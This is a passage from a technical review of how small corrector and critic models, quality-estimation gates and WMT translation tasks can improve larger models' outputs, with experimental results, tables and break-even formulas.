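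GPT-4 also wrote many of the training corrections, so its ratings may have favoured corrections similar to its own. Human judges largely agreed with it, though. When the smallest corrector revised GPT-4's answers, harmlessness rose by 25.4 points in the human ratings and 29.2 points in GPT-4's.

On a test of truthfulness, where style matters less, all three correctors lowered GPT-4's score by 0.2 to 1.2 points and raised Alpaca's by 10 to 17 points. A small model can improve the style of a larger model's answers but can add few facts to them.

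A corrector's value also depends on how well the generator can correct itself. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, they became 26.6 points more helpful and 15.3 points less harmful. With the 7-billion-parameter corrector, they became 17.5 points more helpful and 26.9 points less harmful. A developer who mainly wanted more helpful answers would not have needed the corrector.

### Stream Aligner: correcting one sentence at a time

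Aligner can start only after the generator has finished its answer. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) works one sentence at a time. The generator writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the corrected text. Users see the first words much sooner, and an early correction can affect everything that follows. In a maths solution, for example, the generator can finish the calculation correctly once the corrector has fixed a wrong step.

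The corrections used for training came from GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 110B, all far larger than the correctors, which had 2 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 was also the judge. The smaller corrector made Llama 2 70B's answers 41.2 points more helpful and 36.0 points less harmful, but these gains depend heavily on how many rounds of correction it performed.

| Rounds of correction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
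|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2 | −29.2 |
| 3 | +76.1 | +9.7 |
| 5 | +62.7 | −13.0 |
| 6 | +51.0 | −12.0 |
| 7 | +41.2 | +36.0 |
| 8 | +27.9 | +20.0 |
| 10 | +9.9 | +22.2 |

Both headline numbers come from round 7, which had the best harmlessness score. In round 6, the corrected answers were more harmful than the originals. Lou's team attributes the swings to an unstable evaluation and the later fall in helpfulness to overly long answers. A 48-point jump between neighbouring rounds is hard to explain as a real change in safety, so the harmlessness result is weak evidence.

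The maths result is more interesting because the answers are either right or wrong. The 8-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 3.5 points on 700 competition problems, or about 25 problems. A corrector built from Llama 3 70B raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds, so the corrector's own ability probably did not limit the gain. Lou and colleagues think the corrections mainly help the generator use knowledge it already has.

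The newest generators in the two Aligner studies date from 2024, so neither study shows whether a small trained corrector would improve the models of 2025 and 2026. Those models probably have fewer of the crude safety failures that made Alpaca easy to correct.

### Was the smaller model really weaker?

A smaller model can be the stronger one at a particular task. In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained a 250-million-parameter corrector to read five drafts from a large model and write a better version. The large model was Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM, except in translation, where it was a 2.9-billion-parameter model. The large model's prompt contained only a handful of examples of each task, while the corrector had trained on between 35,000 and 204,000. The researchers also trained the same small model to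 do each task without drafts, so its scores (higher is better) can be compared with the large model's to measure the capability gap.

| Task | Small model alone | Large model alone | Large model, then small corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction (F0.5) | 59.4 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions (ROUGE-L) | 52.8 | 45.6 | 53.4 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | 31.4 | 22.4 | 30.7 |
| English-German translation (COMET) | 75.2 | 74.5 | 77.5 |

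The small model was about as good as the "giant" at grammar correction, slightly better at translation by this metric, and far better at restaurant descriptions and news summaries. For restaurant descriptions, nearly all of the improvement came from the small model's own ability. For news summaries, the giant's drafts made the small model's output worse. The combination clearly beat both models only in grammar correction and translation, so in those tasks the drafts contained something useful that the small model could not produce on its own.

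The researchers then applied the grammar corrector, without retraining it, to PaLM models of three sizes. The small model alone scored 59.4.

| Generator | Alone | Corrected from one draft | Corrected from five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 65.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

Correction raised the score by 13 points when the generator was much weaker than the small model, and by under three points when the two were about equal. When the generator was six points better, correction from one draft lowered the score by almost two points. Using five drafts nearly removed the loss, perhaps because the corrector could keep whatever most of them agreed on. The corrector had trained on drafts from the 62-billion-parameter model, so some of the loss may come from mistakes it had not seen in training. But the 8-billion-parameter model's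 drafts were also unfamiliar, and the corrector improved those very well.

In the two Aligner studies, the corrector was much weaker than GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B in general ability, but it had learned from corrections written largely by models of that class. It could then make similar corrections at a lower running cost, which is useful to a company that wants to improve a cheap chatbot. A laboratory that wanted to correct its strongest model would need people to write the examples. People wrote about a quarter of Aligner's corrections, but the main results pool all the sources, so they don't show how well human corrections would work alone.

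### Giving the same data to the generator

If the corrector's advantage comes from its training data, a developer could train the generator on that data instead of running a second model. The evidence is mixed on which approach works better.

In the Job Bank experiments, training the translator directly on the data was better than correcting a translator that lacked it. In the PaLM experiments, direct training was better for news summaries. The fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model scored 18.5 on ROUGE-2, a measure of shared word pairs, compared with 16.5 for the corrected output. For restaurant descriptions the two were about equal, at 45.2 and 45.6.

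In the alignment studies, adding a corrector worked better than fine-tuning the generator. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the corrected answers and compared it with the original Alpaca followed by a corrector. The two were equally harmless, but judges found the corrector's answers more helpful by 23 points. In maths, Lou and colleagues found that two ways of fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the same questions changed its accuracy by −0.5 and +0.3 points, while sentence-by-sentence correction added 5.8. But both generators were small, and these comparisons don't test whether a larger one might learn more from the same examples.

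Even when training the generator directly would work as well, a corrector is still useful for a model that the developer can't retrain. Training a corrector also takes fewer resources. Ji and colleagues estimate that training a 70-billion-parameter generator on human preferences takes 11 to 22 times as many as training their 7-billion-parameter corrector. The saving shrinks with use, because the corrector has to run on every answer. A third option is to train the generator on the corrected answers, which has its own risks.

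### When a small corrector is worth trying

A smaller corrector is best suited to defects that a stronger generator repeats because it lacks specific information, such as a client's terminology or a company's rules about what a chatbot may say. A simple first test is to put that information in the generator's prompt. If the generator's output is then as good as the corrected output, the corrector is unnecessary.

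The defect has to recur often enough to supply training examples. With 12,500 human corrections, the subtitle corrector lowered the BLEU score. With 25,000 it helped slightly, and with 50,000 it raised the score by a full point. The grammar corrector of Vernikos and colleagues made PaLM's output worse when trained on 1,000 examples, matched PaLM at 10,000 and beat it only with more. Rare but serious failures may never produce enough examples. Upgrading the generator can also make the collected corrections obsolete, because the new model makes different mistakes.

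Training should make copying the corrector's default. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, correctors that first learned to copy did better than those that went straight to correcting. The finished correctors also made few changes to the kinds of text they hadn't trained on. When the 7-billion-parameter version processed GPT-4's answers to maths problems, the score changed by only 0.1%.

Copying by default lowers the break rate, but not to zero. The subtitle corrector helped most on poor translations and could make nearly perfect ones worse. Ji's group found a pattern in the corrector's internal activity that distinguishes correcting from copying. By adding more or less of this pattern after training, they could increase or reduce the amount of rewriting almost linearly. They measured only how much the text changed, not whether the answers got better.

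## Having the weaker model criticise and the stronger one revise

Even a small corrector that copies by default breaks some good outputs, because it writes the final text. A developer can instead have the weaker model criticise the output and a strong model, usually the generator itself, write the final version. This strong model, the *reviser*, decides which comments to act on. The arrangement takes more compute than a small editor, because the strong model has to run twice.

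### Why commenting may take less skill

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) argues that criticism requires less of a weak model than answering or judging does. A critic can help without solving the problem or finding every error. If it notices that an argument skips a condition or that a boundary case needs checking, the stronger model can then apply knowledge that the critic lacks.

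The reviser also acts as a filter on the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic raises a valid objection to a share *d* of wrong outputs, and the reviser turns a share *r* of those into right ones. The critic also objects to a share *f* of right outputs, and the reviser breaks a share *o* of those. If the reviser leaves everything else alone, the fix and break rates are

c = d × r

b = f × o

A poor critic might catch half of the wrong outputs and wrongly criticise 30% of the right ones. If the reviser repairs 80% of the errors the critic catches and accepts only 10% of the false criticisms, c is 0.40, b is 0.03 and the break-even accuracy is 93%. If it accepted every false criticism, b would be 0.30 and the break-even accuracy would be 57%.

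But a reviser that rejects every comment it can't confirm will also reject valid comments about errors it can't detect. If r fell to 20% while o stayed at 10%, break-even would drop to about 77%. So the reviser has to distinguish good comments from bad ones, and a general tendency to leave the draft unchanged is not enough.

### How much each model's size matters

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* measured the three jobs separately by varying the model in one and keeping the largest model in the other two. It used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion. Each pipeline made a single pass over 320 to 500 examples from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the gap between the best and worst scores as each job's model changed, with Qwen3 first and Gemma 3 second.

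| Task and score | Generator varied | Critic varied | Reviser varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting plans: % meeting every constraint | 16.0, 24.0 | 9.0, 8.0 | 32.0, 34.0 |
| News summaries: % of key points covered | 10.0, 25.1 | 8.0, 6.3 | 23.4, 16.8 |
| Logic grids: % of cells right | 8.7, 27.6 | 3.9, 5.8 | 13.4, 17.5 |
| Speeding up programs: % faster and still correct | 28.0, 37.5 | 4.0, 5.0 | 50.0, 17.0 |
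| Missing story sentences: GPT-4's score for fit | 2.8, 2.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 5.6, 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least in all ten comparisons. The reviser's size mattered most in all five comparisons with Qwen3 and in two of the five with Gemma 3. Still, for news summaries with Qwen3, changing the critic moved the score by eight points, almost as much as changing the generator did.

Even a 0.6-billion-parameter critic gave better results than revising from the task and draft alone. Averaged over generator and reviser sizes, it added about 10 points in meeting planning, 8 in logic grids, 9 to 11 in program speed-ups and 5 in summaries. Revision without comments can itself make a draft worse, so these gains alone don't show that the final output was better than the draft. The paper reports that the smallest critic also improved on the initial drafts, but gives no figures for this.

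One example suggests why a small critic can be enough. A meeting plan gave Ronald 60 minutes when the task required 75, and scheduled Nancy partly outside the hours she was free. The 0.6B critic caught the first error and the 32B critic caught both. The researchers scored samples of critiques by hand and found that the larger critic mainly noticed more errors and was not much less likely to mislead. On logic grids, 30% of its critiques contained misleading advice, compared with 36% of the small critic's.

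In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 1,000 writing tasks. A judge model rated larger critics' comments more highly, but the resulting revisions were hardly better on average. Larger revisers followed the same comments more faithfully and gained more from them.

In both studies, the models receiving the weak critic's comments could probably check much of what it wrote, such as whether 60 minutes is less than 75. The meeting and logic tests also left out the hardest problems, and the pipelines limited each output to 700 tokens, leaving models little room to check their own work at length. A model that already does such checks before answering may benefit less from a small critic.

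### What happens when the reviser is weak

A weak reviser can make a draft worse even with a good critique. With a 32B generator and a 32B critic, 12 of the 30 combinations of benchmark and reviser size scored below the unrevised draft. The 0.6B reviser scored below it on all five benchmarks, while the 14B and 32B revisers never did. The pattern held when the largest model in the fixed generation and critique stages was smaller, with 9 of 30 combinations below the draft at 14B and 8 of 30 at 8B. With Gemma 3, 8 of 20 combinations scored below the draft.

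The researchers examined 50 failures of the 0.6B reviser by hand. In 41 of them, the reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply a critique that was not misleading. In a logic grid, for example, it reassigned entries that the critique had not flagged. Weak editors over-correct in the same way without a critic, and this over-correction accounts for most of the damage.

In the other nine failures, the critique was misleading and the small reviser followed it. Given the same drafts and critiques, the 32B reviser ignored the critiques and kept the original answers. That is encouraging, but the sample includes only cases in which the 32B reviser did better than the small one, so it can't show how often a strong reviser is misled.

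A developer who can run only one large model besides the generator should therefore use it as the reviser, not the critic. In most pipelines the generator can both draft and revise, so the small critic is the only model to add.

### Whether the critique causes the gain

Jin's group tested pairs in which the critic was clearly the weaker model. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, commented on answers by the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and IFEval. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Qwen3-1.7B commented on Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and both models reasoned at length before answering. Working alone, the small model solved 24 of those problems and the large one solved 43.

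| Benchmark | Strong model alone | After a weak critique | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51% | 51.99% | About 3 of 198 |
| IFEval | 61.61% | 72.11% | About 57 of 541 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.67% | 75.00% | 2 of 60 |

The gains on GPQA and AIME could easily be due to chance. The IFEval gain is too large for that, but the experiment doesn't show that the critique caused it. The experiment compared the revised answers with the strong model's first answers, and didn't test the strong model revising without a critique. A model that rereads an instruction such as "use no more than 100 words" may shorten its answer without a critique.

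In another condition, the researchers took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and gave them to the strong model with its other answers to the same prompt. On IFEval the model still scored 68.29%, well above the 61.61% of its first answers. Not every prompt had such a harmful critique, so the condition is milder than it sounds. Still, much of the gain seems to have come from revision itself.

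Kim and colleagues included the missing control by holding the drafts and the reviser, Qwen3-8B, constant and changing only the feedback. The drafts scored 72.33 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A trained 8B critic's comments on a different text | +0.55 |
| An untrained 120B critic's comments | +1.49 |
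| The trained 8B critic's comments on this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the trained critic's gain would have come from a second attempt alone. The generic critique added almost nothing, which counts against the argument that a weak critic need only point in a general direction. The useful comments were specific to the draft. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters added only half a point to the reviser's unaided score, so on this task even a large critic was hardly worth using without training.

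### Training a critic by the revisions it produces

A critic meant to improve revisions can be rewarded in training for improving them. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, with a method they call Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO).

1. Collect drafts from several models. The researchers used 10,000 prompts covering dialogue, summaries, question answering, maths and code.
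2. Have the critic write four different critiques of each draft.
3. Have the model that wrote the draft produce five revisions from each critique.
4. Ask a judge model whether it prefers each revision to the draft. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because order can affect its choice.
5. Average the ten results to get the critique's *utility*, *u*, and train the critic to write high-utility critiques more often.

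If the critic originally writes critique *k* with probability *p*(*k*), the training aims for a new probability proportional to

*p*(*k*) × exp(*u* ÷ β)

where β controls how far the critic may move from its original habits. The researchers set β to 0.1, so a critique with a utility of 0.9 gains a factor of e³, or about 20, over one with a utility of 0.6.

The critics had between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the smallest, Llama 2 7B, with five revisers. Each score is the percentage of revisions that GPT-4 preferred to the draft, with ties counted as half, so 50 means no improvement.

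| Reviser | No critique | Untrained 7B critic | RCO-trained 7B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.7 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.4 | 73.9 | 81.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.2 | 69.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 65.2 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.5 | 81.5 | 92.1 |

The untrained critic helped the two weakest revisers and hurt the other three. All five untrained critics made Llama 3 70B's revisions worse than its revisions without a critic, and so did critiques from Llama 3 70B itself. All five trained critics improved its revisions, although they had not been trained with this reviser. The results for untrained critics contradict the finding that any critic is better than none. However, the tasks and measures differ, and GPT-4's preference may reward style, whereas a planning test counts broken constraints.

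For tests with right answers, the results are pooled across all five revisers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 42.1% for the drafts and 54.4% after revision without a critique. Revision with a critique from the 7B critic gave 48.9% when the critic was untrained and 64.3% when it was trained. On GPQA Diamond, revision with the trained critic gave 28.8%, slightly below the 29.6% for revision without a critique. The training apparently helped where a small model could follow the reasoning, but not on graduate-level science.

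The critic's strength also mattered more here than in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 experiments. With Llama 3 70B as the critic, GSM8K accuracy rose to 76.1%. Four of the five revisers were weaker than that critic, which could work out the answer and give it to them. When the researchers varied the critic's size in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 pipelines, the reviser was always at least as large, so a larger critic could add less.

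Yu and colleagues also ran Aligner, the trained 7-billion-parameter editor, on the same drafts. GPT-4 preferred Aligner's edits 46.9% of the time. It preferred the original model's revisions 72.6% of the time when they were made without a critique, 70.8% with critiques from the untrained 7B critic, and 81.1% with critiques from the trained one. Most of the advantage over Aligner therefore came from having the original model do the rewriting. The comparison is unfair, though, because Aligner was trained to make chatbot answers safer and more helpful, not to fix maths or code.

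A laboratory may have no stronger model to act as the judge during training. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, using the untrained Llama as the judge instead of a 72-billion-parameter model lowered the overall score only from 84.3 to 82.6. Using a much less accurate judge lowered it to 77.5, barely above the untrained critic's 75.8.

People are poor at predicting which critiques will help. Pairs of evaluators agreed on which critique was better 59% to 63% of the time, and on which revision was better 74% to 80% of the time. Another critic, trained to write critiques that a judge model preferred, wrote thorough analyses but vague suggestions. A developer should therefore choose a critic by testing the revisions that result from its critiques, rather than by reading the critiques.

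Rewarding the outcome has a weakness too, because a critique can get credit for an improvement that the reviser would have made anyway. Kim's group instead had a judge read the draft, critique and revision. The judge scored whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that aspect improved. A critic trained this way gained 2.78 points on the writing benchmark, compared with 2.11 for one trained only on whether the revision was better.

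### How a critic's mistake reaches the final text

Strong revisers filter out some bad comments, but not all. In the writing experiment, the reviser scored only 0.4 points lower with comments meant for a different text than with no comments. Plausible but wrong advice is more dangerous than irrelevant advice, which is easy to recognise.

Jin's group tested something closer to that on GPQA Diamond. They gave the strong model 16 attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. Without critiques, the model solved 166 of the 198 questions. It solved 179 when each draft got its own weak critique, and 165 when all 16 drafts got the same critique, which was, where possible, one that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Using one bad critique for every draft therefore removed the benefit of criticism, although sharing a critique also made the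 attempts less varied, which lowers this kind of score. Partly for this reason, the group discarded unhelpful critiques before using the rest to train the strong model.

A critique can also lead the reviser to introduce an error even when it isn't wrong about the draft. In one of Yu's examples, a critic advised a model to cite academic studies. The reviser had no way to find any, so it made things up. The advice would have been reasonable for a person with access to a library, so a check of the critique alone might well have passed it.

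A developer can measure this risk by collecting outputs known to be right, attaching plausible but false objections, and counting how many of the outputs the reviser breaks. The result estimates *o* in the formula for the break rate. The test should use the critic's own false objections where possible, because invented ones may be easier to dismiss.

### Why the translation result was different

WMT encouraged entrants in its 2025 correction task to use language models' explanations of translation errors. In the Pacifico entry, the model xTower turned the supplied quality information into a plain-language explanation, which Gemini 1.5 Pro used to correct the translation. Pacifico's corrections slightly lowered the average COMET score, while the organisers' baseline, which gave Gemma error marks without an explanation, left it unchanged. Pacifico's score rose only in Icelandic and fell most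 in Japanese.

The drafts probably explain part of the difference. Phi-4 got 38% of its first answers on IFEval wrong, while most of the WMT translations were already good. By the break-even rule, the same critic and reviser could improve results on the first task and worsen them on the second. For example, if they fixed 40% of wrong answers and broke 8% of right ones, accuracy would rise by about 10 points from IFEval's starting 62%, but fall by about three from a starting accuracy of 90%.

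The critic in the translation system also started from poor information. Lavie reports that in Icelandic, xCOMET-XL, which marked errors for the organisers' baseline, found about 28% of the text that human annotators had marked as wrong. In the other five languages it found 3% to 9%, and on average more than four-fifths of what it marked was text that the annotators had accepted. If Pacifico relied on similar marks, xTower often had to explain errors that weren't there. A fluent explanation could make a nonexistent error more convincing to the reviser than a mark alone would.

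Icelandic had both the weakest drafts and the most complete error marks, so its gain doesn't show which of the two mattered more. Better information can make a critic useful in translation, as the approved examples did for the online shopping texts.

Translation errors may also be harder to verify. A reviser can check a complaint about a 60-minute meeting against the task, but whether a Japanese phrase sounds unnatural is a matter of judgement. The reviser then has to rely on either the critic or its own preferences, and both can lead it to replace good wording. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also an older model correcting translations from about 20 systems, some of them newer, so it may not have been the stronger model.

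The loss was small, though, and was measured only with automatic scores. To find out whether the critic caused it, a team would have to score the untouched translations, Gemini's revisions without any comments, its revisions with xTower's explanations, and its revisions with explanations based on human error marks. If the revisions based on human error marks scored well and those with xTower's explanations did not, the team should focus on improving error detection. If revision without comments already lowered the score, the team would need a different reviser or would have to leave more of the translations unrevised.

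## Deciding which outputs to correct, and where

When most of a generator's outputs are good, a developer can avoid much of the damage from correction by leaving the good ones alone. That requires guessing which outputs are bad before anyone has checked them. *Quality estimation* (QE) predicts how good an output is, or where its errors are, without a reference answer. Before correction, the developer can use it as a *gate*, a rule for which outputs to send to the corrector. During correction, it can mark the words the corrector may change, or highlight them for a human editor. Afterwards, the developer can use it to choose between the original and the edit, or among several candidates.

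A model too weak to edit safely may still be good at estimating which outputs need correction, or where, because an estimator doesn't write any text. Its mistakes affect the translation only if they lead the corrector to make a harmful edit or miss a needed one.

### Adding a gate to the break-even rule

The *catch rate*, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that the gate sends to the corrector. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of right outputs that it sends. All other outputs stay as they were, so one pass changes accuracy by

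change = (1 − a)hc − afb

The table applies this to a generator that is right 95% of the time and the corrector from the worked example, which fixes 40% of wrong outputs and breaks 5% of right ones. The counts are per 1,000 outputs.

| Gate | Wrong outputs sent | Right outputs sent | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 20 | 47.5 | −2.75 points |
| Catches 60%, false alarms 10% | 30 | 95 | 12 | 4.75 | +0.73 |
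| Catches 30%, false alarms 20% | 15 | 190 | 6 | 9.5 | −0.35 |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 | +2.00 |

A fairly ordinary gate turns a clear loss into a small gain, and the corrector has to run on only an eighth of the outputs. A poor gate removes most of the loss but still leaves the system slightly worse than no correction at all. For a gain, the gate needs

h ÷ f > ab ÷ ((1 − a)c)

Here the right-hand side is 0.0475 ÷ 0.02, or 2.375, so the catch rate must be more than 2.375 times the false-alarm rate. Only the first gate meets this requirement, with a ratio of 6 compared with 1.5 for the second. The required ratio rises quickly as the generator improves, to about 6.1 at 98% accuracy and 12.4 at 99%. With the same corrector, the first gate would therefore go from gaining 0.73 points at 95% accuracy to losing about a quarter of a point at 99%.

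The rule is easier to apply if one looks only at the outputs that the gate sends to the corrector. The first gate sends 125, of which 95 are right, or 76%. The second sends 205, of which 190 are right, or about 93%. This corrector breaks even at 88.9% accuracy, so it improves the first batch and damages the second. A developer who knows the corrector's break-even point can label a few hundred flagged outputs and check whether their accuracy is above or below it.

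Gating reduces the gain from correction when the generator is poor. When the generator is 70% accurate, correcting every output adds 8.5 points, while correcting only the outputs the first gate selects adds about 6.9, because the gate fails to select 40% of the errors.

The calculation also assumes that the corrector fixes and breaks flagged outputs at the same rates as other outputs, which is doubtful. The right outputs that a gate flags are probably unusual ones, such as a translation with a rare idiom, and a corrector with similar preferences is more likely to rewrite them. If it broke 20% of the flagged right outputs instead of 5%, the first gate's gain of 0.7 points would become a loss of 0.7. Both rates should therefore be measured on the outputs that the gate flags.

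### Setting the threshold

Most estimators return a score, and the developer decides how low it must be before an output goes to the corrector. A higher cut-off catches more errors and raises more false alarms. Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being wrong. Sending it to the corrector fixes it with probability pc and breaks it with probability (1 − p)b, so sending it is worthwhile if

p > b ÷ (b + c)

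The cut-off for the example corrector is 11.1%, so it should receive any output with more than a one-in-nine chance of being wrong, even though most of those outputs will be right. If breaking a correct output does five times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the cut-off rises to about 38%.

To convert an estimator's raw scores into probabilities of error, the developer has to label some outputs in each score range and count how many are wrong. Upgrading the generator makes these counts out of date, because a smaller share of outputs at any given score will then be wrong.

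In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) designed a gate with this kind of shift in mind. They had GPT-5.4 score each translation without listing errors or giving reasons, and compared prompts using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The curve shows how well a system separates good translations from bad ones, but not how much accuracy drops when the cut-off is slightly wrong. Two of their example systems had similar curves, but one lost accuracy much faster as the cut-off moved away from its best value. They preferred systems that stayed close to their peak accuracy over a wide range of cut-offs, even if that peak was slightly lower, because the competition they were entering used a new method of human annotation and they couldn't know where the best cut-off would fall.

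### Detecting translations with no errors

That competition was WMT's 2026 task on detecting error-free segments, which replaced the correction task. WMT (2026) lists automated post-editing among the task's intended uses, along with filtering training data and deciding what to publish without human review. Entrants label each segment, usually several sentences long, as error-free or not, without seeing a reference translation. A segment counts as error-free if human annotators scored it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. Errors include problems of style and register, and any failure to follow the instructions that came with the text. The overview of the evaluation tasks, also from WMT (2026), lists 21 language pairs.

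The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the wrong and right outputs that a gate flags, and FN and TN are the wrong and right outputs that it passes, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The organisers chose it because one label is likely to be much more common than the other, and a system could get high accuracy by always giving the common one. One of their baselines labels every segment as containing errors, which in a correction pipeline is the same as having no gate.

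Ranking by MCC is reasonable for general-purpose systems, but it can lead to the wrong choice of gate for a particular corrector. The table uses the same generator and corrector as before.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | MCC | Catches ÷ false alarms | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.33 | 6 | +0.73 points |
| 90% | 45% | 0.20 | 2 | −0.34 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.16 | 10 | +0.15 |
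| 30% | 20% | 0.05 | 1.5 | −0.35 |

The second gate has a higher MCC than the third, but it makes the system worse, while the third makes it slightly better. All four gates do better than chance, yet two of them make the system worse. A developer needs to know both rates, which can't be recovered from a single score.

One entry, described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), derived its error-free labels from errors marked by GPT-4.1 mini, which was prompted three times about each translation. The first pass checked the translation alone for language errors, the second compared it with the source for errors of meaning, and the third checked the whole translated document for inconsistent names and terms. The system labelled a segment error-free only if no error remained after the results were merged, so a single false mark was enough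 to fail a segment. The third pass changed about 10% of the quality scores but only 0.7% of the error-free labels, which suggests that a developer who only needs to decide which segments to correct could leave it out.

WMT also entered score-prediction systems in the error-free task automatically, by applying a cut-off to their scores, unless the entrants opted out. How well those scores follow human scores is therefore a useful guide to which estimators would make good gates. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces score-prediction results for eight language pairs from the competition's findings (Lavie and colleagues, 2026). The numbers below measure how closely the differences between an estimator's scores for different translations match the differences between human scores, where 1 is a perfect match. None of these four estimators came first on every measure, and only xCOMET-XXL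 could use a reference translation.

| Estimator | Agreement with human score differences |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | 0.426 |

CometKiwi, which determined the ranking in the 2025 correction task, had the lowest agreement of the 11 evaluators that *Hy-MT3* lists. A language model prompted as a judge would probably be much better at selecting which outputs to correct, although we can't calculate from a correlation what share of the bad outputs it would catch.

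An estimator's size matters less if it has been trained to rate translations. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik et al., 2026), models of at most 4 billion parameters learned to rate English-Malayalam translations from 4,000 examples with human scores and short remarks, such as "Missed some parts". The trained models rated new translations better than larger language models and the leading COMET-style estimators did. As with small correctors, the advantage came from information the larger models lacked, in this case human ratings for a language with no earlier public data of this kind.

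### What counts as an error

The break-even calculation depends on how strictly "right" is defined. *Hy-MT3* reports that Tencent's previous model had at least one accuracy problem in 56% of its translations of 5,000 real-world texts. If "right" means free of all errors, that generator's accuracy is at most 44%, and under the break-even rule nearly everything would go to the corrector. But a fix would then have to remove every error in a text, which is much harder than removing one. This definition would also hide any errors the corrector adds to a text that was already wrong, because a text with three errors counts the same as a text with one.

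A looser standard may fit correction better. A method described in the proceedings of the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026) uses a statistical model to combine the outputs of a jury of language models and decide whether a translation is publishable, meaning that it has no major or critical errors. Correcting only the translations that fail this test would leave alone those with only minor errors, where a weak editor usually does the most needless rewriting.

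Any definition based on scores is also affected by noise in human scoring. In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators scored the same translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With a cut-off at 85, many translations would therefore pass or fail depending on who rated them. Some of a gate's apparent mistakes will be disagreements between raters, so it is worth having two people label the outputs used to test it.

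### Locating the errors

Marking spans is harder than gating because the estimator has to find the faulty words as well as detect that something is wrong. In WMT's 2025 span task, systems marked each error in a translation and graded it major or minor. *Precision* (P) is the share of the system's marked text that human annotators also marked, and *recall* (R) is the share of the annotators' marked text that the system found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR ÷ (P + R), with half credit where the system's grade differs from the annotators'.

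Lavie reports that the best entry, GemSpanEval, averaged 13.47% over 16 language pairs. A second round of human annotation, available for 14 of those pairs, averaged 47.48%. Both scores varied widely across language pairs.

| Translation from English into | GemSpanEval | AIP | xCOMET-XXL | Second human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 35.4 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 93.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 20.6 | 4.6 | 11.5 | 78.0 |
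| Icelandic | 22.3 | 14.6 | 28.7 | 38.2 |
| Ukrainian | 4.1 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 36.9 |
| Czech | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 18.2 |
| Japanese | 5.9 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 12.0 |

The simple mean of the published human scores for the 14 pairs is 40.0%, lower than the published average, and GemSpanEval's mean for the same pairs is 13.0%. Much of the remaining gap comes from four languages (Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian) in which whole segments were often wrong, for instance because a system wrote in the wrong dialect or script, and people easily agree on such errors. Over the other ten pairs, the means are about 27% for the second human annotation and 10% for GemSpanEval. In Japanese and Czech, human annotators hardly agree on which words are wrong, so no estimator could score well.

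Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, point out another problem with the human figure. The same person may have annotated a text both times, and people tend to agree with themselves.

They also show that the estimators' ranking depends heavily on how one measures agreement. The table gives ranks among 13 systems, including several they ran themselves, on two of the 2025 language pairs. *Pooled* scores count all the errors in the test set together, and *averaged* scores give each translation equal weight.

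| System | WMT's measure, pooled | WMT's measure, averaged | Exact matches, pooled | Recommended measure, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| GemSpanEval, main entry | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
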